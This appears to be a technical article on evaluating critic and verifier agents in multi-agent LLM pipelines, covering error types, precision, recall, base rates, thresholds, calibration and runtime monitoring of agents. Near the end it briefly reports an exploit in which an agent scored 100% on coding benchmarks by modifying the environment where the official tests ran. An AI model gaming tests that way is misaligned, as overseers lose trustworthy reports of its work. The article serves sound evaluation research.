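# Measuring whether critic and verifier agents catch errors in multi-agent AI systems

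## What critic and verifier agents do, and what counts as a catch

A multi-agent AI system divides one task among several agents. Each agent is a large language model (LLM) with its own instructions, a way to pass its work to the others, and usually some tools such as web search or a code interpreter. Typically one agent plans, others search, calculate or write, and another checks the work before anyone uses it. One agent's output is the next agent's input, so an unchecked error can pass down the whole chain, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out. Developers add the checking agent to catch such errors.

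A *critic agent* identifies faults in another agent's output so that the other agent can revise it. A *verifier agent* accepts or rejects the output, or scores how likely it is to be correct. Both examine the work of a *generator*, which papers also call the solver, the executor or the primary agent. Many systems combine the two jobs in one agent called a reviewer or a judge, so an agent's name doesn't reliably indicate what it does. Measuring whether an agent catches errors requires first defining what power it has over the output and what counts as an error caught.

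### Where the checking agent sits

In the weakest arrangement, the critic only advises. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline for competition mathematics in which a planner breaks up the problem, an executor produces an answer, and a reviewer either passes the answer on or sends it back with comments. The executor can acknowledge those comments and keep its answer. The study also includes a joint-approval system in which three peer agents discuss a shared answer. Each can approve, reject or revise it, and the answer is released only when all three approve. This system has no separate critic because criticism is part of the approval.

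A critic has more power when it can veto work. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a system of more than 50 agents at their company, Isotopes AI. Its critics test plans, code and outputs against criteria fixed in advance, and a rejection forces another attempt before the user sees anything. The company's engineers argue that where errors get caught matters far more than how many agents there are. When a single agent calls one tool after another, it has to look for its own mistakes. When a parent agent assigns subtasks in parallel, one sub-agent may assume that the fiscal year ends in December and another that it ends in March, and the parent receives conflicting results without seeing the assumptions behind them. The engineers report that their design intercepts over 90% of errors internally. Any such figure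 depends on what the developers count as an error and as an interception.

Other checking agents only give scores. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews systems in which the critic attacks a score that another agent has proposed. In DEBATE, the critic plays devil's advocate against the scorer, and in CourtEval, a prosecutor and a defender argue before the grader revises its score. The review also covers judges that inspect the intermediate steps of an agent's work as well as the end product. In one comparison on DevAI, a set of 55 AI development tasks, such a judge disagreed with the majority of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, against 31% for a single LLM judge. The gap is large, but it comes from coding tasks with explicit requirements, and a research report has fewer of those to check.

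More criticism is not always better. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case in which critique among peers suppressed a correct minority view.

### Three kinds of error in one report

Suppose a pipeline writes a research report on whether home air purifiers help people with asthma. A search agent collects studies, an analysis agent works through public data, a writing agent drafts the text and a critic reads the draft. The draft has three faults.

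A *hallucination* is a statement with no basis in the sources or the world, such as a citation, complete with authors, journal and year, for a randomised trial that nobody ran.

It also reports that yearly purifier sales and yearly hospital admissions for asthma have a correlation of −0.95 over fifteen years. Almost every year, sales rose and admissions fell. Any two quantities that follow sloping straight lines over time correlate at exactly +1 or −1, whatever they measure, so the −0.95 mostly reflects the two trends. This is an *invalid correlation*, an association that arises from something other than a link between the two quantities. Shared trends are one source. Another is confounding, in which a third factor, such as household income, drives both quantities. Selection can also produce an invalid correlation, when the way people enter the sample creates the pattern. So can making many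 comparisons, because testing 100 unrelated pairs at the 5% significance level will produce about five significant correlations by chance. A critic that only recalculates the correlation will get −0.95 again and find nothing wrong.

Finally, the draft cites a survey in which purifier owners had fewer asthma attacks than other people, and concludes that purifiers prevent attacks. The survey exists and the draft reports its result accurately. But owners may also be richer, smoke less or live further from busy roads, and an observational survey cannot separate those explanations. This is an *unjustified conclusion*, a claim stronger than its evidence. The claim may still be true, so the reference label for this item has to record whether the evidence supports the claim rather than whether it is true.

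Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar scheme in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They took correct answers to exam-style questions and had a model write flawed versions, each with one planted error: a fabricated fact, reversed logic, an overclaim, or a missing qualification that the answer needed. Fabrication corresponds roughly to hallucination and overclaiming to the unjustified conclusion, but their scheme has no equivalent of the invalid correlation.

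Li and colleagues' results are a good reason to consider each kind of error separately. Seven LLM judges picked the better answer from each pair. On a hard subset, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on 90.8% of the overclaim items and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 72.4%, although Li and colleagues consider the two models close in broad capability. The judges' ranking on omissions was nearly the reverse of their ranking on fabricated facts (a rank correlation of −0.86). Seven judges is a small sample for a rank correlation, but a critic's record on invented citations is still weak evidence about its record on causal claims.

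### From a flag to a repair

Suppose the critic correctly judges that the purifier report is not fit to publish. That judgment may still not count as a catch, because there are five stages between a fault in the draft and a sound final report, and the critic's contribution can fail at any of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fail in the purifier report |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The critic flags faulty work and passes sound work | It rejects every draft, good or bad |
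| Localise | It points to the faulty claim | It objects to a genuine citation next to the non-existent trial |
| Explain | It gives the real fault as its reason | It calls −0.95 a calculation error and misses the shared trend |
| Be heeded | The writing agent changes the passage | The writing agent acknowledges the warning and resubmits the same text |
| Lead to repair | The change removes the fault | The writing agent substitutes another trial that does not exist |

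Error detection can look easier than it is, because a critic that flags everything catches every error. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence, with a medical error in only one note of each pair. The models saw the notes one at a time and had to decide whether each contained an error. Random guessing gets both notes in a pair right a quarter of the time when the two classes are balanced, and 13 of the 15 models scored below random guessing.

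In most of the pairs where a model flagged both the faulty note and its corrected version, it had quoted the faulty sentence as its evidence on the faulty note. The model had found the right place, but its flag carried little information because it raised one whether or not the error was there. These were fairly small models given no examples, and larger ones may well do better, but counting flags alone is a flawed measure for any model.

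A critic can also flag an error but give the wrong reason. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice faulty premises in recommendation tasks, scores the explanation separately from detection. A response earns two points if it states the core cause of the problem, one if its explanation is related but incomplete or imprecise, and none if it names a different issue. This score is called localisation, though the rubric rewards explaining the problem at least as much as locating it.

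Li and colleagues measured how often a judge with the right verdict also had the right reason. For each correct verdict, a separate model checked whether the judge's explanation identified the relevant error or point of comparison. On the hard subset, 245 items that at least one judge had got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations passed 83.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's passed 44.4%. These rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary material because of how the subset was selected. Lucky correct verdicts are also common when a judge chooses between two answers, since guessing succeeds half the time.

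Wrong reasons matter because the generator acts on them. If the critic rejects the purifier report, saying the survey sample is too small, the writing agent will add a caveat about sample size and leave the non-existent trial in the final version, but the rejection would still count as a success in a tally of flagged reports.

Under a strict definition, a critic catches an error only if it flags the faulty item and gives a reason that matches the known fault. Anyone who uses a looser definition, such as a flag anywhere in a faulty document, should state it, because the same critic will score higher under it. Uptake and repair need separate counts because they depend on the generator and the system's rules as much as on the critic. In the advisory pipeline that Yang and colleagues studied, most correct warnings left the next answer unchanged.

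### Why the system's accuracy hides the critic

A system's final accuracy does not show how well its critic catches errors, because it also depends on how often the generator is right unaided. Suppose two pipelines each write 100 reports. In pipeline A, the generator gets 90 right and the critic approves everything, so 90 reports end up correct. In pipeline B, the generator gets 60 right, the critic catches half of the 40 faulty reports, and the generator repairs all 20 of those without spoiling any sound ones, so 80 end up correct. Ranking the critics by final accuracy would put A's above B's, even though A's caught no errors.

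Final answers can also be right for bad reasons. *SymDiag* (2026) notes that outcome-only evaluation cannot detect a correct answer that rests on unfaithful reasoning or locate the step where a derivation went wrong. If good trials later showed that purifiers do prevent asthma attacks, the purifier report's conclusion would be scored as correct, even though all three faults would still be in the text.

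### How often checking fails in recorded runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which sorts 14 failure modes into three categories: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Six experts developed it by reading 150 traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The researchers then had o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, apply the classification to 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. They report high agreement between the model's labels and human ones.

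In the October 2025 version of the paper, task verification accounts for 23.5% of the labelled failures. This includes missing or incomplete verification (8.2%) and incorrect verification (9.1%); the rest is premature termination, where a run stops before the work is done. In a subset of 210 traces, the whole category accounts for 21.3%. In the purifier pipeline, verification would be incomplete if the critic checked only that every citation was formatted correctly, and incorrect if it looked up the non-existent trial and passed it anyway. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* matches one of its own cases to the same part of MAST. In that case, a sequential pipeline committed to a confident probability although no later stage had checked that the earlier evidence had any substance.

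The traces come from the GPT-4 family, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, working on coding, mathematics and general agent tasks. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages should not be taken to describe systems in late 2026. MAST is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some MAST failure modes, such as the loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent holds its own context. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports that other researchers classify failures by stage of execution or by causal history.

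The 9.1% is a share of all labelled failures, many of which have nothing to do with checking, so it is not the rate at which verifiers go wrong. Calculating how often a verifier misses an error requires knowing how many errors it had the chance to catch, and MAST does not count those.

In the paper's appendices, Cemri and colleagues report verification faults in runs that ended successfully, so a successful run doesn't prove that the checking worked. They also reproduce a trace in which a critic reported a nonexistent error with a stated confidence of 10.

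## Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose the pipeline that wrote the purifier report produces 50 more reports with 20 claims each. Experts check all 1,000 claims and find that 50 are faulty. The critic flags 40 of those 50 and gives the right reason each time, so its recall is 80%. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound claims, a false alarm rate of 10%. This means 95 of the critic's 135 flags are wrong, even though both rates look respectable.

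### What counts as one item

These rates are per claim, and the same flags give very different rates when counted per report. If false alarms are independent, a report with 20 sound claims has only a 12% chance of getting no flags (0.9 to the power of 20), so the false alarm rate per report is 88%. A report with one faulty claim among 20 gets at least one flag 97% of the time. Recall is therefore 97% per report, compared with 80% per claim, but the critic is nearly useless for deciding which reports to send back because it flags almost all of them.

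*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much real verifiers' scores depend on the unit being scored. Mathematical experts marked 1,860 steps as right or wrong in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to competition problems. The researchers then scored 29 verifiers on judging single steps, judging whole solutions (one wrong step makes a solution wrong) and identifying the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on sound items and on faulty ones, was 83% per step, 86% per solution and 52% for the first wrong step. Among the seven proprietary models, it came second per step and sixth at finding the first wrong step. The first-wrong-step test used a separate prompt, which may explain part of the drop. Scoring whole solutions is more lenient because a verifier can flag a correct step by mistake and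 still be right that the solution is wrong.

When a critic marks passages of text rather than numbered claims, scoring needs a rule for when a marked passage matches a faulty one. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations in answers that rely on tools, counts a faulty passage as found only if the text it shares with the critic's marked passage is more than 75% of the text the two cover together. If the critic marks 20 characters inside a faulty phrase of 40, the overlap is only 50%, so a correct observation counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

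Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored one annotator's markings against those of other annotators on the same text. When the first annotator's passages lay entirely inside the region the others had marked, exact matching gave an average score of 0.03 and character overlap gave 0.61. A metric that accepts any passage inside that region gave 1.00, but it also gives 1.00 for marking a single character there.

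Free-form flags also make it impossible to calculate a false alarm rate, because nobody can count the sound passages that the critic might have flagged and didn't. Precision, the share of flags that point to real errors, is still easy to calculate. Splitting the text into claims beforehand makes a false alarm rate possible, but the rule for splitting then affects the score too, as Belikova and Rykov point out.

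### Which outcome is positive

Scores also depend on which outcome counts as *positive*. If a faulty claim counts as positive, a false positive is a false alarm. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tests verifiers on questions about medical images, counts an answer as positive when the verifier accepts it, so a false positive is a missed error.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It can change depending on which class is treated as positive. The example critic's F1 is 0.43 when faulty claims are the positive class, but 0.94 when sound claims are, even though its 1,000 decisions are the same. With sound claims as the positive class, a critic that never flags anything gets 0.97.

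In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 2,464 expert judgments on whether an agent's investment-banking work met a given criterion. The work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a verifier that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without finding a single fault. The researchers therefore treat "unmet" as the positive class and use F1 for that class as their main measure, on which such a verifier would score zero.

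### The table and the formulas

With faulty claims as the positive class, the example critic's decisions fall into four groups.

| | Critic flags | Critic passes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claim | 40 catches (true positives, TP) | 10 misses (false negatives, FN) |
| Sound claim | 95 false alarms (false positives, FP) | 855 correct passes (true negatives, TN) |

A weaker generator might give the same critic 1,000 claims, 300 of them faulty. If the critic still flags 80% of the faulty claims and 10% of the sound ones, it makes 240 catches, 60 misses, 70 false alarms and 630 correct passes.

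| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | 50 faulty | 300 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | How many of the errors does the critic catch? | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | How much sound work does it flag? | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | How often is a flag right? | 30% | 77% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | How often is any decision right? | 89.5% | 87% |
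| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Are recall and precision both high? | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2 | How well does it separate faulty from sound, if both count equally? | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | How far does it agree with the labels beyond chance? | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | How strongly do flags and faults go together? | 0.45 | 0.69 |

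In the formula for kappa, chance agreement is how often the critic would match the labels if it placed its flags at random. In the first batch, 5% of the claims are faulty and the critic flags 13.5%. Random flags would agree with the labels on 0.05 × 0.135 + 0.95 × 0.865 of the claims, or 82.9%. The critic's actual agreement is 89.5%, which is 39% of the way from 82.9% to perfect agreement.

Accuracy is the most misleading measure in the table. A critic that never flags anything is 95% accurate on the first batch, while the working critic is only 89.5% accurate. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) calls this the accuracy paradox and gives an example with the same 95% figure. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because a critic that flags nothing scores only 50%, as does one that flags everything.

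### The same critic at two base rates

Between the two batches precision rises from 30% to 77%, although the critic has not changed. Precision follows from the recall r, the false alarm rate f and the base rate b, the share of claims that are faulty before any checking:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

At a base rate of 5%, this gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 30%. Sound claims outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so false alarms outnumber correct flags even when the false alarm rate is modest and recall is high. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for a verifier that accepts correct answers, with the solver's accuracy in place of the base rate. The base rate depends on the generator, so improving the generator lowers it and makes an unchanged critic's warnings less trustworthy.

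Warnings with low precision can still be useful. In the first batch, a flag raises the probability that a claim is faulty from 5% to 30%, and a pass lowers it to 1.2%. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) describes a more extreme case, a medical test with 99% recall and a 5% false alarm rate for a condition that affects one person in 1,000. Only 2% of its positive results are correct, but a positive result still makes the condition 19 times as likely. The test is useful for deciding whom to examine next, but a positive result is very poor grounds for treatment. Likewise, a critic with 30% precision can reasonably trigger a second look at a claim, but it shouldn't delete claims unsupervised.

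F1, kappa and the Matthews correlation also shift with the base rate, so comparing them across test sets can be badly misleading. A critic that flags every claim gets an F1 of 0.46 on the batch with 300 faulty claims, which is higher than the working critic's 0.43 on the batch with 50.

### Balanced accuracy or the Matthews correlation

Researchers disagree about which single number to prefer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for the measure in their title, or equivalently for Youden's J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate. They focus on judges that developers use to compare how often different models misbehave. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J, so a judge's errors make the difference look smaller. The example critic, with a J of 0.70, flags 13.5% of the first batch and 31% of the second, a gap of 17.5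 points, which is 70% of the true 25-point gap. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 62% when choosing by F1.

Chicco and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation because it is high only when recall, precision and the two corresponding rates for sound items are all high. The medical test in their example has a balanced accuracy of 97% but a Matthews correlation of only 0.14, because 98% of its positive results are wrong. However, they advise against using the correlation to compare results from different datasets. In another of their examples, classifier A gets 70% of both classes right on evenly split data and has a correlation of 0.4, while classifier B gets 80% of both right on data with 5% positives but has a correlation of only 0.3.

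The two recommendations are compatible because they serve different purposes. Balanced accuracy suits comparisons between test sets, while the Matthews correlation describes performance at one base rate, which should be the rate expected in use. Neither replaces recall, the false alarm rate and the base rate. A reader can calculate every measure in the table from those three numbers but can't recover them from a single F1 score.

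Two summary scores are sometimes more informative together than either is alone. On Hard2Verify's single steps, GPT-4.1's accuracies on correct and wrong steps had a mean (balanced accuracy) of 56% and a harmonic mean of 25%. Together, these figures imply that one accuracy was about 98% and the other about 14%. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct, so the 14% must be GPT-4.1's recall on wrong steps.

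### Thresholds and ROC curves

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Suppose the example critic scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be faulty. Flagging everything above 0.5 gives the same 80% recall and 10% false alarm rate as before. A stricter threshold of 0.8 lowers them to 60% and 2%, and a looser one of 0.2 raises them to 96% and 30%.

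A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. A verifier that guesses follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The height of the curve above the diagonal is Youden's J. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty claim scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Connecting the three points above with straight lines gives an area of 0.92.

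That excellent-sounding number averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) also reports the false alarm rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. The example critic's rate at that threshold is just under 30%, so if 50 of 1,000 claims were faulty, only about one flag in seven would be right. The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which does show the effect of rare errors but, like precision, changes with the base rate.

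When errors are rare, choosing the threshold that maximises a summary score can produce a critic that misses most of them. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated two overlapping groups of data and found the best threshold for several metrics as one group became rarer. When the rarer group made up 30% of cases, the best threshold for the Matthews correlation caught 77% of that group. When it made up 1%, the best threshold caught 32%. For F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, the share caught fell from 61% to 18%. The overlap between the groups stayed the same, so these falls came entirely from the choice of threshold. They also show that kappa has the same weakness.

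Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold with the highest J, using labelled data separate from the final test data. In the example, that threshold is 0.5, where J is 0.70. J is 0.58 at the stricter threshold and 0.66 at the looser one.

### Calibration

A verifier's scores are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 30% of the claims it scores at 0.3 are faulty. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell faulty work from sound, which AUROC measures. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, measured both for verifiers that predict whether an agent will succeed at its task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the verifier's predictions were off by only 5 percentage points on average, but its AUROC was just 0.60. On MATH, a harder set, a different verifier had an AUROC of 0.69, but its predictions were off by 18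 points on average. Relabelling the scores can fix the calibration on MATH, but it cannot make the GSM8K verifier much better at spotting failures.

Calibrated scores don't guarantee a low false alarm rate either. Sadhuka and colleagues give a constructed example, presented here as counts. Of 100,000 runs by an agent, a verifier gives 99,000 a 0.5% chance of success and 1,000 a 50% chance. Both figures are correct, so 495 runs in the large group succeed and 500 in the small one. A developer who wants a 1% false alarm rate stops every run scored below 1%. This stops the whole large group, including 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded, so the false alarm rate is about 50%.

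The developer has confused two probabilities. A calibrated score is the probability that a run with that score is good. The false alarm rate is the probability that a good run gets a low score.

### Controlling false alarms while the agent is still working

A verifier that checks an agent after every action can raise a false alarm at any check, stopping a run that would have ended in a correct answer. As with the report of 20 sound claims, a small false alarm rate at each check can add up to a large one over the whole run. Sadhuka and colleagues propose E-valuator, a method that limits the false alarm rate over the whole run and works with any verifier that produces scores.

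1. *Collect finished runs.* The developer records the verifier's score after each action and whether the final answer was correct, then divides the runs at random into two halves.
2. *Learn how failing runs score.* On the first half, the method trains a simple classifier for each point in the run (after one action, after two, and so on). The classifier estimates the chance of success, g, from the scores so far. If s is the share of all runs that succeed, the evidence of failure is M = (1 − g)/g × s/(1 − s). With s at 60% and g at 30%, M is 3.5, so these scores are 3.5 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.
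3. *Set the alarm level.* In the second half, the method takes only the successful runs and notes the highest M that each one reached at any point. It places the alarm level near the top of those values, so that no more than a chosen share α of successful runs should ever cross it. A margin for sampling error keeps the chance of setting the level too low below a second chosen value, δ.
4. *Watch new runs.* After each action the method recalculates M and raises the alarm the first time M crosses the level.

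Using the highest value makes the limit hold for a run of any length, because if a successful run's highest value does not cross the level, none of its other values do.

The approach comes from *sequential hypothesis testing*, a branch of statistics for data that is checked repeatedly as it arrives. If M were exact, its expected value would stay at 1 during a successful run. Ville's inequality would then limit the chance of M ever reaching 1/α to α, so an alarm level of 20 would keep false alarms to 5% without step 3. But M is only an estimate, and when Sadhuka and colleagues tried a variant that relies on the inequality, its false alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit on several datasets.

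The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, so a new generator, a different mix of tasks or a changed verifier prompt requires fresh calibration. With the settings in the paper, a limit of 10% also requires at least 49 successful runs in the second half; with fewer, the alarm never goes off. The limit applies only to false alarms, so if the verifier's scores carry little information, the method will stay within the limit but miss most failures. A developer who worries more about misses can swap the roles of success and failure and limit the miss rate instead.

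Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, with three agents and fairly weak verifiers (AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70). It kept false alarms within the limit on all six. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the limit was 40%, and E-valuator caught 78% of the failing runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones. Thresholding the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of the failing runs but stopped 60% of the successful ones. Applying step 3 to the raw scores, without calculating M, stopped only 12% of the successful runs but caught only 36% of the failing ones. The calculation of M and step 3 therefore both contribute, although few users would accept a verifier that stops 31% of successful runs.

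Stopping early also saves computing. On MATH, an agent monitored by E-valuator used 84% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) it would otherwise have used, while the other methods needed more than 98% for similar accuracy. But the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Stopping early is therefore worthwhile only where computing is expensive and losing a correct answer does little harm.

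### Choosing an operating point from the costs

No summary score can decide how many false alarms are worth one more catch, because the answer depends on the consequences. In the purifier pipeline a false alarm might cost a few minutes of rechecking, and a miss might put a non-existent trial into print. A developer can assign a cost to each and add them up:

total cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

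The next table does this for the example critic, with each miss adding 10 to the total and each false alarm adding 1.

| Flag claims that score above | Recall | False alarm rate | Cost with 50 faulty | Cost with 300 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 2% | 219 | 1,214 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 10% | 195 | 670 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 30% | 305 | 330 |
| Never flag | 0% | 0% | 500 | 3,000 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 950 | 700 |

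The middle threshold gives the lowest weighted error total when there are 50 faulty claims, and the loose threshold gives the lowest when there are 300. If a miss is weighted only five times as heavily as a false alarm, the strict threshold has the lowest total in the first batch, at 119 against 145 for the middle one. A developer who improves the generator should therefore revisit the critic's threshold.

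If the critic's scores are calibrated, the best threshold for flagging can be calculated directly. Passing a claim that has probability p of being faulty has an expected loss of p × (loss from a miss), and flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × (loss from a false alarm). Flagging has the lower expected loss when p exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, so the critic should flag any claim with more than about a 9% chance of being faulty.

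Developers who maximise J implicitly choose how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if they never state a ratio. J gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false alarm rate. In the first batch, a point of recall is half a claim and a point of false alarm rate is 9.5 claims, so maximising J treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In the second batch, the ratio is about 2.3.

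The same arithmetic can change which judge is better in one of Collot and colleagues' own cases. On 1,000 items, 83 of them violations, judge A missed 20 and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B missed 36 and raised 69. B scores higher on F1 and accuracy, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice, which it is for comparing models. But A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms, so as a critic inside a pipeline, A is better only if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

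These calculations assume that every catch prevents all the harm the error would have caused. If the writing agent ignores half of the correct warnings, a catch prevents half as much harm on average, and the best threshold is stricter.

### When the critic gives no verdict

The two-by-two table has no cell for an *abstention*, a check that yields no judgement because the critic crashed, ran out of time or produced unreadable output. Leaving abstentions out makes the critic look better than it is. Suppose the critic gives no judgement on 15 of the 50 faulty claims and 100 of the 950 sound ones in the first batch. It catches 28 of the 35 faulty claims it does judge and flags 85 of the 850 sound ones, so on judged claims its recall is still 80% and its false alarm rate is still 10%.

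The critic's effective recall depends on what the system does by default with the other 115 claims, which the critic left unjudged. If the system lets them through, the critic stops 28 of the 50 faulty claims, an effective recall of 56%. If the system holds them back, it stops 43 faulty claims, or 86%, but it also holds back 185 sound claims, or 19%. Neither default is right for every pipeline, and a developer can compare them by assigning a cost to each unjudged claim, such as the price of a human check.

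The abstention rate, like the flag rate, needs separate figures for faulty and sound claims. The overall rate of 11.5% doesn't show that the critic failed to judge 30% of the faulty claims but only 11% of the sound ones. This gap could arise if long, tangled claims both cause time-outs and contain more errors. The critic would then abstain most often on the claims that most need checking.

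## Building test cases with known errors

The rates in the previous section came from a batch of 1,000 claims that experts had sorted into sound and faulty. Producing those labels is most of the work of testing a critic. A developer can produce them by planting errors in sound work, asking experts to label errors that the generator made on its own, or running a program that determines whether an output is correct.

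| Source of labels | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The developer knows the place and kind of every fault and chooses how many there are | The faults may not resemble the ones the generator makes |
| Natural errors labelled by experts | The faults are real | Experts are expensive, miss errors and disagree with each other |
| Execution or proof | The check is cheap to repeat and involves no opinion | It covers only the requirements that someone has turned into a test |

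Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used all three in *FindTheFlaws*. They planted errors in solutions to mathematics and science questions and used program tests to confirm bugs in code. They also had experts mark the natural errors in GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions and in arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language.

Testing an output by running it gives stronger evidence when the output fails than when it passes. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) test computer-generated models of how materials deform by running each one on a large sample of deformations. A single violation of a physical law proves a model faulty, but a pass shows only that the sample contained no violation.

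In the purifier report, a program could look up the non-existent trial in a registry, but it could not determine whether a survey of purifier owners justifies a causal conclusion. An expert, or someone who knew what the evidence supported before planting the overclaim, has to label that error.

### How to plant an error

1. *Start from sound work.* If the original already contains a mistake, a critic that finds it gets charged with a false alarm. Recchia and colleagues began with 187 questions from a set called TheoremQA that had expert-written solutions, and kept only 95. In the others, the original had mistakes or too little detail to check, or the model they used to plant errors failed to produce a reasonable one.

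2. *Insert one fault of a stated kind and severity.* In a sound version of the purifier report, the developer might change "owners had fewer attacks" to "purifiers prevent attacks". The key then records the sentence, the kind of error (unjustified conclusion) and the severity (it changes the report's main advice). With one fault per item, it is clear which fault a flag should match. An early mistake in a calculation makes later steps wrong too, so Recchia and colleagues asked their experts for one unambiguous first error. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions to questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the experts modified 165 of the 198 drafts, mainly to make the errors subtler.

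3. *Confirm that the fault matters.* Many edits do no damage. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, made faulty attempts at command-line and scientific computing tasks by cutting short the script that solves the task or by corrupting one of its output files. Of the 279 resulting attempts, 75 still met every requirement. Had all 279 counted as errors, a critic that judged every attempt correctly would have had a measured recall of only 73%. For code, running the tests settles the matter. For prose, a second expert can judge whether the change would mislead a reader.

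4. *Add clean controls.* These are sound items, included to expose a critic that flags everything. The controls should go through the same preparation as the faulty items, because otherwise the critic may react to traces of editing. For the GPQA questions, a model rewrote the sound solutions as numbered steps too, and experts checked them. Some controls should also contain a harmless change. Zhang and colleagues added an extra step that only reads data, for instance, which a good verifier should accept. In the purifier report, the equivalent would be a reworded sentence with the same meaning.

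5. *Hide the key.* The critic must not be able to infer the labels from file names, comments or edit histories. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the code that generates verifiers has no access to the code that holds the labels. They also recount an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving a single task, because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify. Developers should not tune the critic on the test items either.

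Choosing items because a particular model fails on them makes a test harder, but it also biases comparisons against that model. For half of their programming set, Recchia and colleagues selected 325 buggy programs that GPT-4 had wrongly judged correct. GPT-4's recall on those bugs is zero by construction, so the set cannot fairly compare GPT-4 with other critics.

Scoring the critic's explanations against the key adds some error. Recchia and colleagues showed a model both the sound and the flawed version of each solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the key for 93% of the TheoremQA items but only 74% of the GPQA items. A critic that sees only the flawed version and matches the key for 70% of the GPQA items may therefore be scoring close to the practical maximum.

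### Whether planted errors are easier to find

A planted error could be easier to find than a natural one because it clashes with the correct text around it, or harder if an expert designed it to be deceptive. It's unclear from the published evidence which effect is stronger.

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early test of whether skill at finding planted errors carries over to natural ones. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had found it in a review (McAleese et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these examples, and it caught more planted bugs than human contractors paid to review code. On code with natural errors, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases.

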